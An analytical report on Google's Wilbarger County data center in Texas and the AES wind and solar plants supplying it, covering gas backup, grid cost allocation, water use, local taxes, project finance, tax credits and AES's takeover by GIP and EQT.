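A data center with enough on-site gas engines can keep working when ERCOT tells large customers to cut their use, and it can accept a strict limit on what it draws from the grid. A site like Kilby can use gas to start operating without waiting for a grid connection.

An on-site plant still depends on its pipeline, and a site with no grid connection has no backup if the gas stops. In February 2021, freezing weather shut down gas wells and power plants across Texas and contributed to days of blackouts. Kilby's location helps because the site is on one of the country's largest gas fields. Lee reported that producers there sometimes have to pay pipeline companies to take gas away, so Chevron's fuel should be cheap.

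Speed is a weaker argument for gas than it was because buyers now reserve large turbines years ahead. AEP said in July 2026 that it had secured about 13 GW of them for use through 2031 (Patel, 2026, *AEP Plans $4 Billion Fuel Cell Power Plant for Google*). Chevron already had seven turbines on order in April, when Fortune (2026) reported that Kilby could start as early as late 2027, but by June the expected start was 2028.

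Smaller machines are one way to avoid the wait. AEP (2024) offered fuel cells to customers who needed power quickly while the grid was being expanded. But AEP ordered the fuel cells for Cheyenne in January 2026, in a deal worth about $2.65 billion (Reuters), and full service is not due until almost three years later. Four Horizons should be running before then. On the published schedules, none of the gas projects in the table will be running before the wind farm, although AES had a head start of several years on its grid connection.

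Gas can also be expensive when a data center uses it only as backup. The Cheyenne plant will cost about $4 billion, or $5.7 million per megawatt. If it ran at 90% of capacity for 20 years, construction would cost about $36 per megawatt-hour, before fuel, maintenance or profit. If it ran only 30% of the time, that figure would be $108. Gas engines usually cost less than fuel cells, but their construction cost per megawatt-hour also rises when they run less, so anyone who builds an on-site gas plant has a reason to run it often. A grid plant can spread its costs over many customers.

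Emissions depend more on how many hours the gas plants run than on where they are. At full load, Wilbarger would need at least 2.7 million MWh a year beyond what the wind and solar plants produce. Supplying all of that from efficient gas plants, which emit roughly 0.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide per MWh, would produce about 1.1 million tonnes a year. Running the whole campus on gas would produce about 3 million tonnes. Most of the climate benefit therefore comes from building the wind and solar plants, and it would remain even if on-site gas engines filled the gap. Grid backup has a further advantage because some grid power is carbon-free.

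Fuel cells are cleaner than most gas plants in some respects. Bloom Energy, which makes the fuel cells for Cheyenne, said in 2024 that they emit almost no nitrogen or sulfur oxides and 34% less carbon dioxide than the plants they would displace on the grid that serves much of the mid-Atlantic. The 34% is a manufacturer's figure for a different grid, and the saving would be smaller wherever fuel cells replaced efficient gas plants.

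Carbon capture could cut emissions much further. Ehsan reported that a storage site in Wyoming is to take most of the fuel cells' carbon dioxide, but that capture on Tallgrass's turbines was still under study. Williams pointed out in October that AEP hadn't published a capture rate, and that methane leaks before the gas reaches the plant would add to the project's emissions. Until the capture equipment is running, Cheyenne is better described as a gas project with plans for carbon capture than as a clean project.

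### Why Google chose gas at Meitner

Google's stated reason was "to ensure reliable operations". It didn't explain why Meitner needed gas for this when Wilbarger apparently doesn't.

Intersect's business model is part of the explanation. The company says it places industrial customers beside "dedicated gas and renewable power generation", and it had been active in the two counties since 2022. But Google could have changed the plan for the gas plant and chose to go ahead with it. Global Energy Monitor's references include a permit application dated 13 May 2026, two months after Google completed the purchase, and a final permit dated 28 May.

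The grid connection may be the more important difference. AES had already secured its interconnection agreements at Wilbarger. Latitude Media reported that the generation at Meitner will be dedicated to the data center. If Google couldn't get enough firm grid power there by the date it wanted, gas engines would be the obvious way to cover the shortfall. This explanation is an inference, since Google has published no grid figures for Meitner.

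Google may also have on-site gas at Goodnight, another of its Texas sites. State regulators approved 525 MW of grid load there that must shut down on request, and Trinetti described a proposal for a 933 MW on-site gas plant, more than three times the size of Meitner's main engines. The plant has pipeline capacity under contract from December 2026, but permit and water problems were still unresolved in September. Crusoe started that project, so the gas plan may be weaker evidence of Google's preferences than Meitner is.

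Other companies combine clean-power contracts with gas. Meta announced a large solar purchase in Texas in September 2026, but the solar project is less than half the size of the gas plant planned for Meta's El Paso data center (Nutall, 2026, in *Meta Announces Large Solar Purchase Agreement in Texas*).

Google appears to decide site by site. It will accept gas where it thinks the grid can't supply enough firm power in time, even though any gas at Meitner after 2030 would conflict with its goal of carbon-free electricity at every hour. Wilbarger shows that Google is willing to build without on-site gas when a developer provides a strong grid connection along with wind and solar.

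## Effects on other customers' bills, water and the county

Once fully built, the Wilbarger campus will probably raise other Texans' electricity bills slightly, because it will take more from the grid than its plants supply, especially when power is scarce. With only the first two buildings running, it could raise or lower bills. The site should use far less water than a data center cooled by evaporation. The county will gain few permanent jobs from the power plants, and its tax revenue will depend on agreements that are mostly not public.

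Google said that building beside new power plants reduces "the need for new infrastructure" and makes better use of the existing grid. It also said it pays for projects "designed to drive down monthly bills for local communities". Other customers would be better off only if the plants would not have been built otherwise, or if Google paid more toward the grid than the cost of serving it.

### Whether the plants are additional

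A purchase of clean power is additional if it leads to generation that would not otherwise exist. Google describes the 7,800 MW it has contracted in Texas as "net-new". This is a weaker claim than additionality, because it covers any plant that wasn't running before, including one that another customer would have paid for.

Four Horizons was already under construction at the end of 2025, but Google may have committed to the wind farm well before the February announcement. The shortage of permitted wind farms is a better reason to doubt that Google's purchase added new generation, because AES could probably have sold the output to someone else. The best counterargument is that the buyer who lost out then had to pay for a different plant. That is plausible for solar but less so for wind, because federal delays were holding up new wind farms regardless of what buyers would pay.

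Google has a stronger claim to credit for Crescent, which AES still describes as planned, because having a large customer next door may well determine whether AES builds it.

The difference is large. Using the earlier estimates of the plants' output, this is how much extra power the rest of the grid would have to find, averaged over a year:

| Plants AES would have built without Google | Campus drawing 850 MW | First two buildings drawing 520 MW |
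|---|---|---|
| Neither | 310 MW | None (20 MW surplus) |
| Four Horizons only | 688 MW | 358 MW |
| Both | 850 MW | 520 MW |

The middle row seems the most likely. If it is right, Google's purchase offsets about a fifth of the full campus's demand, while the two plants would generate the equivalent of 64% of it.

### Whether the site avoids new power lines

In a policy paper on Texas transmission costs, Bennett and Piracci (2026) attributed the grid's current expansion mainly to new industrial customers and to congestion caused by wind and solar plants. They asked whether households should share the cost equally.

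The Wilbarger design helps with congestion because the data center would use most of the plants' output on site on a windy day. It does much less to reduce the cost of serving a new industrial customer, because on a still winter evening the full campus would import almost as much power as a data center with no plants. Google's statement about infrastructure could therefore be true of exports and the shared substation but wrong about the lines that bring power in. The transmission company's studies would show which lines need work, but neither AES nor Google has published them.

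### Prices when the wind drops

Texas has an energy-only market. *Data Center Growth in Texas*, a University of Texas white paper by Lin, Arzumanyan and colleagues, explains that generators there earn money mainly from the electricity they deliver, and that very high prices during shortages are supposed to reward plants for being available. A customer that adds demand during a shortage raises the price for everyone buying at the time.

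If other Texans are using 60,000 MWh in a windless evening hour, and the extra 803 MWh for Wilbarger raises the market price from $150 to $155 per MWh, their electricity would cost $300,000 more for that hour. A hundred such hours a year would cost them $30 million. The $5 increase is hypothetical, and the real one could be close to zero on a mild night and far higher in a shortage. Most households have fixed-price plans and would see the increase only when they renewed.

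The plants also lower prices when they send power to the grid. With only two buildings running, the site would have a surplus of about 236 MW on the windy night described earlier and 557 MW on the windy spring afternoon. But electricity is already cheap in those hours, so a few hundred extra megawatts save other customers little.

The evidence on how data centers have affected Texas electricity prices is mixed. Lin and colleagues wrote that wholesale prices have become more volatile and have generally risen in recent years, a trend with many possible causes. But prices stayed low in the summer of 2026 despite record demand.

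Traders expect data centers to raise power prices. In April, the value of a Texas solar contract fell 5.6%, or about $2 to $3 per MWh, on news that data centers would likely be delayed. That is perhaps $30–40 a year for a household that uses 14 MWh annually, if its supplier passed all of it on. The fall was one day's reaction to news about many projects, and it reflects traders' expectations rather than data centers' actual effect on prices. It is still more informative than a general price trend because it separates the effect of news about data centers from most other causes.

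AES has answered the complaint about prices in Indiana, where it owns the utility serving Indianapolis. AES Indiana's *Powering What Matters to Central Indiana* cites a Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory study that compared states and found that real electricity prices fell where demand grew fastest, while states with shrinking demand generally saw them rise. The utility attributes this to more customers sharing the grid's fixed costs. That reasoning is sound up to a point, but cheap electricity also attracts large customers, so low prices may have caused some of the growth in demand. The argument also applies best to wires with spare capacity, and much less to a windless evening when the system is short of generation.

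### How Texas divides the cost of the transmission grid

Texas pools the cost of its high-voltage grid. Each local utility pays a share based on its customers' demand at four moments in the year, the system's highest peaks in June, July, August and September. The industry calls this method 4CP, for "four coincident peaks". The calculation has two steps:

charge per MW = yearly cost of the grid ÷ average total demand at the four peaks

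customer's share = charge per MW × customer's own average demand at those peaks

The local utility passes the charge on to retail suppliers and their customers. A large customer that uses no power at those four moments can therefore avoid nearly all of the charge, however much power it uses during the rest of the year.

This example uses round numbers. The grid costs $5 billion a year, and all other customers together draw 79,150 MW at the peaks. The household in the last column draws 4 kilowatts.

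| Data center's draw at the four peaks | Charge per MW | Data center pays | Household pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 850 MW | $62,500 | $53.1 million | $250.00 |
| 104 MW | $63,088 | $6.6 million | $252.35 |
| 0 | $63,171 | Nothing | $252.68 |

The bottom row is also what the household would pay if the data center didn't exist. A data center that pays in full therefore saves the household $2.68 a year if serving it doesn't require new lines. This illustrates AES Indiana's argument, which holds until new lines add $53 million a year to the cost of the grid. That would correspond to very roughly $500 million of construction.

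The 104 MW row shows the full Wilbarger campus on the sunny summer afternoon described earlier, with its own plants producing 746 MW. If the meter at a shared connection records only the net flow, Google could owe about an eighth of the full charge without switching off any servers. The campus would still need lines that can bring in 803 MW on a winter night. In that case, about $65 million of new lines would be enough to leave other customers worse off. Neither company has said how it will meter the site.

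One campus would have a tiny effect on each household's bill. For ten campuses of this size, the difference between the campuses paying in full and paying nothing would be about $25 a year per household, excluding the cost of any new lines. By August 2026, the governor's office put requests to connect to the Texas grid at more than 474 GW, so the method of charging large users matters much more than any single site.

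### The proposed replacement

Senate Bill 6 required the PUCT to review this method and amend its rules by 31 December 2026, according to K&L Gates' *Request for Comments on Texas PUCT Draft Report Regarding Transmission Cost Recovery*. The commission concluded that under the current rules, existing customers would pay a growing share of the cost of lines for large computing sites (Texas Policy Research's *Texas PUC Responds to Abbott on Data Centers*).

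The Public Utility Commission of Texas' *Proposal for Publication* (2026), from July, would make three main changes:

- It would replace the four summer peaks with twelve, one for each month. Winter peaks often come in the dark, when solar panels produce nothing, so the Wilbarger campus would find it harder to keep its draw low at every one.
- It would set a minimum bill. A large customer would pay for at least the peak demand it had contracted for, or for its own highest demand in the past year if that was greater. The bills would start when the capacity was ready, whether or not the customer had switched anything on, and would run for at least 20 years.
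- The customer would pay cash for the lines and substation work that connect it, and the utility could not put those costs into general rates.

The minimum bill is the most important change. *Inside the PUC's Cost-Allocation Overhaul with PUC Chairman Gleeson*, a podcast interview with the commission's chairman, says it is meant to stop large customers from eliminating their share of costs by cutting back at a few predictable peaks. If Google had contracted for 850 MW, its minimum bill would be based on 850 MW, and the output of AES's plants on summer afternoons would no longer reduce what it pays.

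The ban on putting connection costs into general rates applies only to interconnection agreements signed after the rule takes effect. AES had signed its agreements by February 2026, so the ban would not cover Wilbarger unless the companies sign new ones. The text sets no such cut-off for the minimum bill, though the bill applies only to customers covered by the PUCT's separate rule on large-load connections.

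The commission took comments until 11 August and asked whether the minimum should shrink over time, so the final version may be milder. In September it softened the connection rule by dropping a non-refundable fee and giving projects more time to meet their deadlines (DiGangi (2026), in *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection*). The July proposal would have used that fee to reduce everyone's transmission charges. There was no sign by November of a final vote on the transmission charges, so the four-peak method presumably still applied.

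The largest gap concerns upgrades deeper in the grid. Masum (2026) points out in *Who Pays for the High-Powered Grid that Data Centers Need?* that the proposal is clear about the wires at a data center's site but not about upgrades that ERCOT finds necessary elsewhere. Governor Abbott told the commission in June to make data centers pay in full for the infrastructure that serves them. A month later, the commission was still asking the public whether "interconnection costs" should include upgrades elsewhere in the grid.

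### The dispute over Google's data center in Indiana

AES and Google are already arguing with a consumer group about this kind of cost in Indiana. On 7 October 2026, state regulators approved AES Indiana's plan to supply a Google data center in Monrovia, southwest of Indianapolis. According to AES Indiana's *Google pays for what Google needs*, Google will cover the full cost of serving the site under a contract of at least 15 years, with financial guarantees, a minimum level of demand and exit charges. The company projects savings of about $770 million for its 533,000 customers.

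The savings depend on how much power Google uses. New Project Media's *Indiana regulator clears AES Indiana's project to serve Google data center* reported that Google would contribute more than $770 million toward the utility's fixed costs at the forecast level of demand, but about $300 million at the minimum. Over 15 years, that averages $96 a year for each customer at the forecast level and $38 at the minimum.

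The consumer group Citizens Action Coalition had asked the regulators in June to change the plan so that the data center paid its "full and fair share" (Citizens Action Coalition's *IURC Must Prioritize Public Interest in AES Indiana Data Center Proposal* (2026)). After the order, the group worried mainly about $74 million of transmission upgrades that other customers might have to fund (Cassel's *Indiana approves AES plan to power Google data center in Monrovia* (2026)). The companies and the regulators say that Google will pay for the whole project. Cassel puts the project's cost at $737 million, while AES Indiana cites $1.3 billion in new investment, so the figures probably cover different things.

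If customers paid the full $74 million, each would pay a one-time charge of about $139. Even the lower estimate of Google's contribution is four times as large. On those numbers, customers would still gain overall, but the estimates of Google's contribution are AES Indiana's own.

The cost of regional grid upgrades is hard to assign to one customer because a regional line serves many. An expert cited in *Are data centers really paying their share?* (Paullin, 2026) said that local grid projects are fairly easy to trace to one data center, but that regional ones raise harder questions about who benefits and how to divide the cost across jurisdictions.

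Suppose a line is nearly full and ordinary growth would overload it in five years. A data center arrives and overloads it now, and a replacement costs $100 million. There are at least three defensible bills:

- The data center pays $100 million, because nobody would be building the line today without it.
- It pays about $29 million, the cost of spending the money five years early at 7% interest.
- It pays for the share of the new line it uses, perhaps 40%, and other customers pay for the rest because they use it too.

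A company can say that it pays "100%" of its costs under any of these methods, so the promise means little without a definition of which costs belong to the customer.

The problem gets worse as a data center expands. The coalition's program director, Ben Inskeep, said the Indiana plan covers only the first 390 MW of a site that other AES filings suggest could reach 1,200 MW (Indiana Public Media's *Activist group blasts energy project related to Monrovia data center* (2026)). An upgrade that looks like general reinforcement today may turn out to be one that the later phases depend on.

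The regulators have also reopened an earlier decision that let AES Indiana raise its rates by $71 million. The coalition argued that during that case the utility had played down the chance of a large data center arriving, according to Indiana Public Media's *IURC agrees to reconsider AES Indiana rate case following Google, BlackRock developments* (2026). Inskeep called the regulators' decision to take more evidence "very unusual".

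Wilbarger County differs because AES is not the local utility there. It sells power to Google in a competitive market, and no regulator has to approve the price or examine a contract for its effect on households. Under this arrangement, AES can't add the cost of an unused power plant to Texans' bills, but Texans rely on statewide transmission rules for the kind of protection that Indiana's regulators wrote into a single order.

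### Google's $30 million energy fund

Google addresses affordability most directly through its Energy Impact Fund, which will spend $30 million across Texas over three years, starting in 2026. Community groups can apply for money to weatherize homes and public schools, improve energy efficiency, reduce bills and train energy workers.

Texas has a little over 30 million people, so the fund comes to about a dollar each, too little to compensate customers in general for higher market prices or transmission charges. But if weatherizing a home cost $7,500, the whole fund would pay for 4,000 homes, and those households would save money every year. Google hasn't said how much will go to Wilbarger County.

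Other companies are also spending on local causes. *Data centers spend $340M to improve reputations in rural Texas* (Lozano Carver, 2026) describes $340 million of such spending by an industry facing a public backlash. These donations are voluntary. A minimum transmission bill would be worth more to most households because it would last 20 years and grow with the size of the data center.

### Air cooling and water

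Nearly all the electricity a data center uses becomes heat. Many large sites remove it by evaporating water in cooling towers, which works well because evaporation carries away a lot of heat. Air cooling works more like a car radiator. Fluid in a sealed loop carries heat from the servers to outdoor coils, where fans blow air across them. The fluid recirculates, so the system loses almost no water.

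Google says the Wilbarger data center will use "advanced air-cooling technology" and will need water only for "critical campus operations like kitchens". It has not described the cooling equipment. The promise applies once the site is complete, so it does not cover water used for concrete and dust control during construction.

Evaporating a liter and a half of water removes about one kilowatt-hour of heat. If the first two buildings hold 470 MW of computing equipment, avoiding evaporative cooling would save up to about 4.5 million gallons of water a day. Vernon's roughly 10,000 residents would use a third as much, 1.5 million gallons a day, at 150 gallons each.

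Wilbarger County could not easily spare that much water. Much of its groundwater comes from the Seymour Aquifer, a set of shallow sand and gravel deposits that farmers also pump for irrigation. Lin and colleagues warn that water-intensive cooling raises doubts about long-term supply in the drier parts of Texas, and recommend sealed systems, recycled wastewater and public reporting of water use. Google's plan appears to meet the recommendation for sealed systems. The company's broader goal of replenishing more water than it consumes matters less here, because water restored to another river basin doesn't refill this aquifer.

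The drawback is that air cooling uses more electricity. In dry air, evaporation can cool water well below the air temperature, which a radiator can't do. On a 100°F afternoon, an air-cooled site may need compressors, like those in a household air conditioner, to remove the heat. If the compressors added 5% to the computing load, the first two buildings would draw another 24 MW. The extra demand would be greatest on hot afternoons, close to the summer peaks that determine transmission charges.

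Some of that electricity would come from power plants that also use water. A gas plant with a cooling tower evaporates roughly 200 gallons per megawatt-hour, so supplying 24 MW all day would take about 115,000 gallons, less than 3% of what air cooling saves. Air cooling clearly saves water overall, but it costs Google money and uses a little of the grid's capacity.

RFD-TV's *Texas County Uses Tax Incentives to Steer Data Center Development* reported that commissioners in Floyd County, also in Texas, would insist on air cooling in any tax deal for a proposed Amazon campus, to protect groundwater. Google has announced air cooling for its Wilbarger County data center, but an announcement is easier to change than a contract with the county. Neither Google nor Wilbarger County has said whether they have such a contract.

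### Jobs and tax revenue

AES gives figures for both power plants on its project pages:

| Plant | County receiving the tax revenue | Jobs at the peak of construction | Permanent jobs | New tax revenue over the plant's life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crescent (solar) | Wilbarger | More than 350 | 4–5 | "Tens of millions" |
| Four Horizons (wind) | Baylor | More than 300 | 7–10 | "Tens of millions" |

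Together, the plants would provide 11 to 15 permanent jobs, most of them at the wind farm in the next county. The construction job figures are peaks, and those jobs would be temporary. AES doesn't say how many would go to local people.

The tax figures are vague. If Crescent paid $30 million over 30 years, the average would be $1 million a year, which would be useful in a small county but not transformative. The money from Four Horizons would go to Baylor County, not Wilbarger. Landowners in both counties would also earn rent.

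The data center could bring in much more tax revenue. Its first two buildings have a registered construction cost of $1 billion. If the county taxed their full value at 0.5%, a rate chosen only for illustration, it would collect $5 million a year, not counting taxes on computing equipment. Google's announcement included no figures for tax payments or permanent jobs at the site.

The county's property tax revenue from the project depends heavily on any tax abatement, an agreement in which a county gives up part of that tax to attract a project. No abatement for the Google site has come to light. If one exists, it should appear in county records, because Texas commissioners have to vote on abatements in public.

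Wilbarger County has made at least one similar deal. In December 2025, Win Graham, the judge of nearby Young County, said a solar developer there would pay $2,439 per megawatt each year in place of some taxes, more than Jack and Wilbarger counties had negotiated (Olney Enterprise's *County Proposes PILOT Payment Plan for Solar Farm*). Graham didn't name the Wilbarger project. If it was Crescent, the county would receive less than $1.33 million a year from those payments, which could still add up to AES's "tens of millions" over several decades.

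### What local people have said

County Judge Greg Tyra, who had spent about two years working on the deal, said in Google's press release that the project would bring growth and stability that "might have otherwise passed us by". Residents' opinions of the project are much harder to find.

People in nearby Archer County have been more openly wary of another Google proposal, known as Project Raptor, on about 2,800 acres. More than 50 residents came to a county workshop in May about the tax effects of the data center and a separate battery project, according to Archer County News' *County Discusses Tax Implications of Data Center, BESS Projects*. On 22 June the commissioners voted unanimously to refuse the tax abatement requested for the data center, though they did not reject the data center itself (Archer County News' *County Denies Project Raptor a Tax Abatement* (2026)). In Young County,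 opponents of the solar farm want no abatements for solar or data center projects because they fear for farmland, water and rural life.

A tax abatement is often a Texas county's only bargaining tool with data center developers, and it works only if the company wants the money. Martinez, Tauber and colleagues (2026), in *The 8 data centers that could transform one Texas county*, counted at least 248 planned data centers in the state, nearly half of them outside city limits, where county officials have little power to regulate development. Floyd County is trying to exchange an abatement for air cooling, while Archer County kept the tax revenue and gave up that leverage. Wilbarger County has Google's public promise on water, but any terms it obtained in return for tax relief are still unknown.

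## How AES pays for the plants, and its change of owner

AES will probably pay for most of the wind farm with federal tax credits and with bank loans backed by Google's 20-year contract. AES and its partners have to supply the rest. When AES announced the Google deal, it needed more capital than it could easily raise. Five days later it agreed to sell itself to a group of investment funds, and the sale closed on 2 December 2026.

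### AES's business and its technology customers

AES owns or operates 34,740 MW of power plants and runs six utilities in Indiana, Ohio and El Salvador. Renewable plants and batteries make up 54% of its generating capacity, but the division that runs its gas, coal and oil plants earned the most in 2025. AES reports that this division brought in 39% of earnings before interest, tax and depreciation, compared with 32% for renewables.

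AES ended 2025 with a backlog of 12.0 GW of projects that had signed contracts but were not yet running, including 5.7 GW under construction. When AES announced the Google deal, chief executive Andrés Gluski cited a different total, nearly 12 GW of data center agreements, which included plants already running. The backlog also includes projects for mining companies and utilities. In November 2025, AES (2025) said that hyperscalers accounted for 4 GW of the backlog, which was then 11.1 GW.

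Corporate customers of all kinds make up nearly two-thirds of the backlog, and they signed about 85% of AES's long-term renewable contracts in 2025, excluding storage. Google was the largest corporate buyer that year (AES 2026, February press release). That gives Google a lot of bargaining power, especially since it now owns the developer Intersect.

Four Horizons, at 945 MW, made up nearly a third of the capacity that AES's American renewables business had under construction at the end of 2025.

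AES earns money from preparing sites as well as selling power. AES (2026) reported in its quarterly filing that US development services added $55 million to its renewables margin in the first quarter of 2026, compared with a year earlier. Some of that could be for work at Wilbarger, but AES didn't name the customers.

### How a project company borrows against a contract

AES typically uses project finance for a new American plant, in roughly these steps:

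1. AES sets up a separate company to own the plant. This project company holds the land rights, the permits and the PPA.
2. The project company signs the PPA. AES tries to set a price that covers the expected cost of borrowing and its target return.
3. Banks lend the project company money for construction, with the plant and the PPA as security. The loan is non-recourse, so if the project fails, the banks can take the plant but can't make AES repay the debt.
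4. Partners buy shares in the project company, which reduces the amount AES has to invest.
5. When the plant starts running, longer-term loans and money from tax credits replace the construction loan.
6. The customer's payments cover running costs first, then the loan. The owners get what is left.

Solar and battery projects that AES is building in Puerto Rico follow this pattern. The Department of Energy's *AES MARAHU* lists a project company, Clean Flexible Energy, as the owner and AES and TotalEnergies as its sponsors. It also lists a federal guarantee for $861.3 million of loans.

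AES owns 75% of the Four Horizons wind farm, the same share it holds in most of its newer American plants. The other 25% therefore probably belongs to a regular partner rather than an investor AES found for this project.

AES's budget for its American backlog, more than $12 billion for 7.6 GW, works out at about $1.6 million per megawatt. At that rate, Four Horizons would cost about $1.5 billion. If loans and tax credits covered 80% of the cost, the owners would have to find $300 million, and AES's share would be $225 million. (The 80% is an assumption, and the backlog includes solar and batteries as well as wind.)

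AES remains financially exposed even with non-recourse loans. As of the end of March 2026, it could still be required to put another $1.5 billion into projects as they reached agreed milestones.

No construction loan for Four Horizons is publicly known. Companies often keep such loans private, and AES could have paid for early work from its own funds, so this isn't a warning sign by itself. Banks have lent to wind farms in the area before. Proximo's *Invenergy closes $1.2bn financing for 4 projects* (2024) describes loans for four projects, including a 200 MW wind farm in Baylor and Wilbarger Counties.

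Credit is also available for Texas solar. In December 2026, the developer Zelestra obtained $754 million from HSBC and Natixis for three projects totaling 489 MW (Mishra (2026), in *Zelestra secures $754m financing for three Texas solar projects*). At the same rate per megawatt, a 545 MW plant like Crescent could raise about $840 million. Such financing can include short-term loans that the developer repays from tax credits, so the long-term debt may be smaller than the total.

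### What federal tax credits add

The owner of a new wind or solar plant can usually choose between two federal tax credits. The production tax credit pays about $30 for each megawatt-hour the plant produces in its first ten years. The investment tax credit is usually 30% of the construction cost and comes when the plant enters service. Wind farms in windy places tend to do better with the production credit.

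Developers rarely owe enough tax to use the credits themselves. One solution is tax equity, in which a bank or other company invests in the project in return for a share that includes the tax benefits. Since 2023, AES has also sold credits directly to other taxpayers at a discount. It passed on $604 million from such sales to its partners in the projects between January and April 2026.

AES earned $1.54 billion from tax credits and related tax benefits in 2025, up from $1.31 billion in 2024. All of it came from American renewables, including $166 million from solar projects at AES Indiana. AES had forecast earnings of $3.95–4.35 billion for the year by a measure that includes these benefits, so the benefits probably made up more than a third of the total. AES stopped reporting that measure in 2026 because the tax benefits made it too variable.

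If its output matches the earlier estimate, Four Horizons would earn about $99 million a year in production credits, on top of the $132 million from Google at $40/MWh. The federal government could therefore provide more than 40% of the wind farm's income during the first ten years.

### The deadlines in the 2025 tax law

The tax law of 4 July 2025 cut short the credits for wind and solar. Under the law and the Treasury guidance that AES describes, a plant's deadline depends on when construction began:

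| Start of construction | Plant must enter service by |
|---|---|
| 2024 or earlier | No deadline under the 2025 law |
| 2025 | End of 2029 |
| 1 January to 4 July 2026 | End of 2030 |
| After 4 July 2026 | End of 2027 |

Four Horizons was under construction by the end of 2025, so the 2030 deadline doesn't apply to it. If work began in 2025, AES has until the end of 2029 to finish the wind farm, 18 months after the latest completion date it has given. If work began in 2024, an older four-year test would normally give AES until the end of 2028, only six months after that date. A developer that misses the four-year limit can still try to show that it worked continuously, but that is harder to prove. AES has signed contracts for all the turbines it needs for its 2027 American wind projects, which removes one common cause of delay.

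Crescent's position is harder to judge, because "construction" can begin for tax purposes well before anyone installs a solar panel, such as when a manufacturer starts building a transformer for the project. AES has a program for qualifying projects early this way. If it didn't qualify Crescent by 4 July 2026, the plant would have to be running by the end of 2027, which looks very difficult. Projects that started after 2025 also face limits on Chinese-made equipment.

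The deadline for batteries is much later. A storage project can receive the full credit if construction begins by 2033, so AES could add batteries at Wilbarger years from now and still qualify.

AES expects the "vast majority" of its backlog, though not necessarily all of it, to keep qualifying for the credits. It also warned that further Treasury guidance could have a material effect. The expectation covers projects that had contracts at the end of 2025, which may not include Crescent.

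### What a missed deadline would cost

AES and Google almost certainly agreed on a price expecting the plants to earn tax credits. If Four Horizons lost the credits, the owners would absorb the loss unless the contract allowed the price to change.

This example assumes a construction cost of $1.5 billion, a price of $40/MWh and running costs of $35 million a year. It discounts future income at 7% a year and ignores other taxes and anything the wind farm earns after 20 years.

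| | With tax credits | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly income after running costs, years 1–10 | $196 million | $97 million |
| Yearly income after running costs, years 11–20 | $97 million | $97 million |
| Value of that income when the plant opens | $1.72 billion | $1.03 billion |
| Value minus construction cost | $220 million gain | $470 million loss |

AES would need about $60/MWh instead of $40 to make up for the missing credits. A short delay would probably cost less than the table suggests, because the tax rules generally treat each turbine separately. If a fifth of the turbines missed the deadline, the loss would be about $140 million.

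Lenders would also reduce their loans if they expected a plant to miss its deadline, and AES would have to make up the difference during construction. It could ask Google for a higher price, or abandon the project and pay damages. The separate project company could make abandoning the project cheaper for AES, because Google's claim might be limited to a company whose only asset was an unfinished wind farm, plus whatever guarantees AES had given.

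Cost overruns raise the same problem. AES wrote that prices in its American power contracts generally don't rise with inflation, so Google's price is less likely to follow consumer prices.

### The sale to Global Infrastructure Partners and EQT

AES told investors in March 2026 that without a sale it would have to cut or eliminate its dividend, issue a large number of new shares, or both, possibly within the year. It said its American renewable projects bring in only modest cash in their early years and that it had few businesses left to sell (Good (2026), in *AES shares fall after long-awaited $10.7B take-private acquisition is announced*). Good reported in May that a later filing put the need at about $2 billion between 2026 and 2030. AES also told shareholders that its "ability to maintain a leading position with big tech customers" was a reason to go private.

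The main buyer was Global Infrastructure Partners (GIP), an investment firm owned by BlackRock. GIP offered $15 a share in June 2025 and was the only bidder in that round. Congress then cut the tax credits, and a pension fund that had planned to invest alongside GIP withdrew. EQT, a Swedish investment firm that had made its own offer and dropped out, later joined GIP in the fund's place. In November, GIP lowered its offer to $14.25, partly because of changed tax assumptions and the performance of AES's renewable plants. After AES objected, GIP raised the offer to $14.75. The group returned to $15 after a press report in February 2026 pushed up AES's share price.

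The companies signed the agreement on 1 March, five days after AES and Google announced the Wilbarger deal. Google's contracts may have helped AES defend the price, but the agreed price was no higher than GIP's first offer, made more than eight months earlier.

The offer was 13% below the 27 February share price of $17.28, and the shares fell to about $14.30 on the day of the announcement. Reports of an imminent sale had inflated the earlier price. EQT (2026) instead compared the offer with the average price before the first such reports in July 2025, and found it 40.3% higher. Analysts at the investment bank Jefferies still called the deal "disappointing" for shareholders. Barclays saw it as a bad sign for renewable developers' returns, since many developers had argued that data center demand was raising profits.

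Some shareholders filed two complaints to stop the sale (Swagath, 2026, *AES sale to BlackRock-led group faces shareholder complaints*). On 26 June, AES (2026) announced that shareholders had voted to approve it.

The European Commission approved the sale in October, and New York's utility regulator ruled that the sale needed no further review, according to secwatch.observer's *AES merger clears EU Commission and NYPSC* (2026), an automated summary of an AES filing. Ohio's utility regulator and the federal committee that reviews foreign investment also approved it (secwatch.observer, *AES wins final FERC approval for $15.00/share takeover by GIP/EQT consortium*, 2026). The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission gave the last approval on 17 November, as AES (2026) announced that day. AES listed no approval from a Texas regulator.

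AES (2026) announced on 2 December that the sale was complete. The buyers, who include the California public employees' pension fund CalPERS and Qatar's sovereign wealth fund, paid $10.7 billion for the shares (Didymus (2026), in *Deal Roundup*). Including debt, the deal was worth about $35.1 billion, up from $33.4 billion in March. Since the price of the shares hadn't changed, AES had presumably borrowed more to keep building.

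### Whether the new owners make delivery more secure

The best argument for the sale is that the new owners could easily supply the $2 billion AES needs, since GIP manages more than $193 billion and CalPERS has $563 billion. A private AES can also keep investing in plants that take years to pay off without worrying about its share price or a dividend for public shareholders.

The buyers said they would fund the whole purchase price with their own capital rather than loans, which should keep the takeover from adding to AES's debts. But Paul Hastings (2026), a law firm, said it was representing Goldman Sachs and Citi on "committed financing to support" the acquisition. The firm didn't explain what the money was for. Both statements could be true if, for example, the banks had agreed to replace existing AES loans that lenders may call in after a change of owner.

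AES still has a lot of debt. It paid $353 million in interest in the first quarter of 2026, a rate of about $1.4 billion a year. If returns are lower than expected, the new owners could slow new projects or sell plants. EQT expected its fund to be 75–80% invested after the purchase, which limits how much more that fund can put into AES. Funds of this kind usually sell their investments within ten to fifteen years, so AES will probably change owners again before Google's contracts end.

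The Qatari stake should not endanger the tax credits, because the 2025 law's limits on foreign ownership are aimed at companies linked to China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

The public will probably learn less about the plants. AES's shares no longer trade, and the company plans to end its registration with the federal securities regulator, according to secwatch.observer's *AES completes $35.1B GIP/EQT take-private; Falú named CEO, Gluski chairman* (2026). AES's annual report has been the best evidence of the wind farm's schedule and ownership. Without it, outsiders may not hear of a delay until the wind farm fails to start on time.

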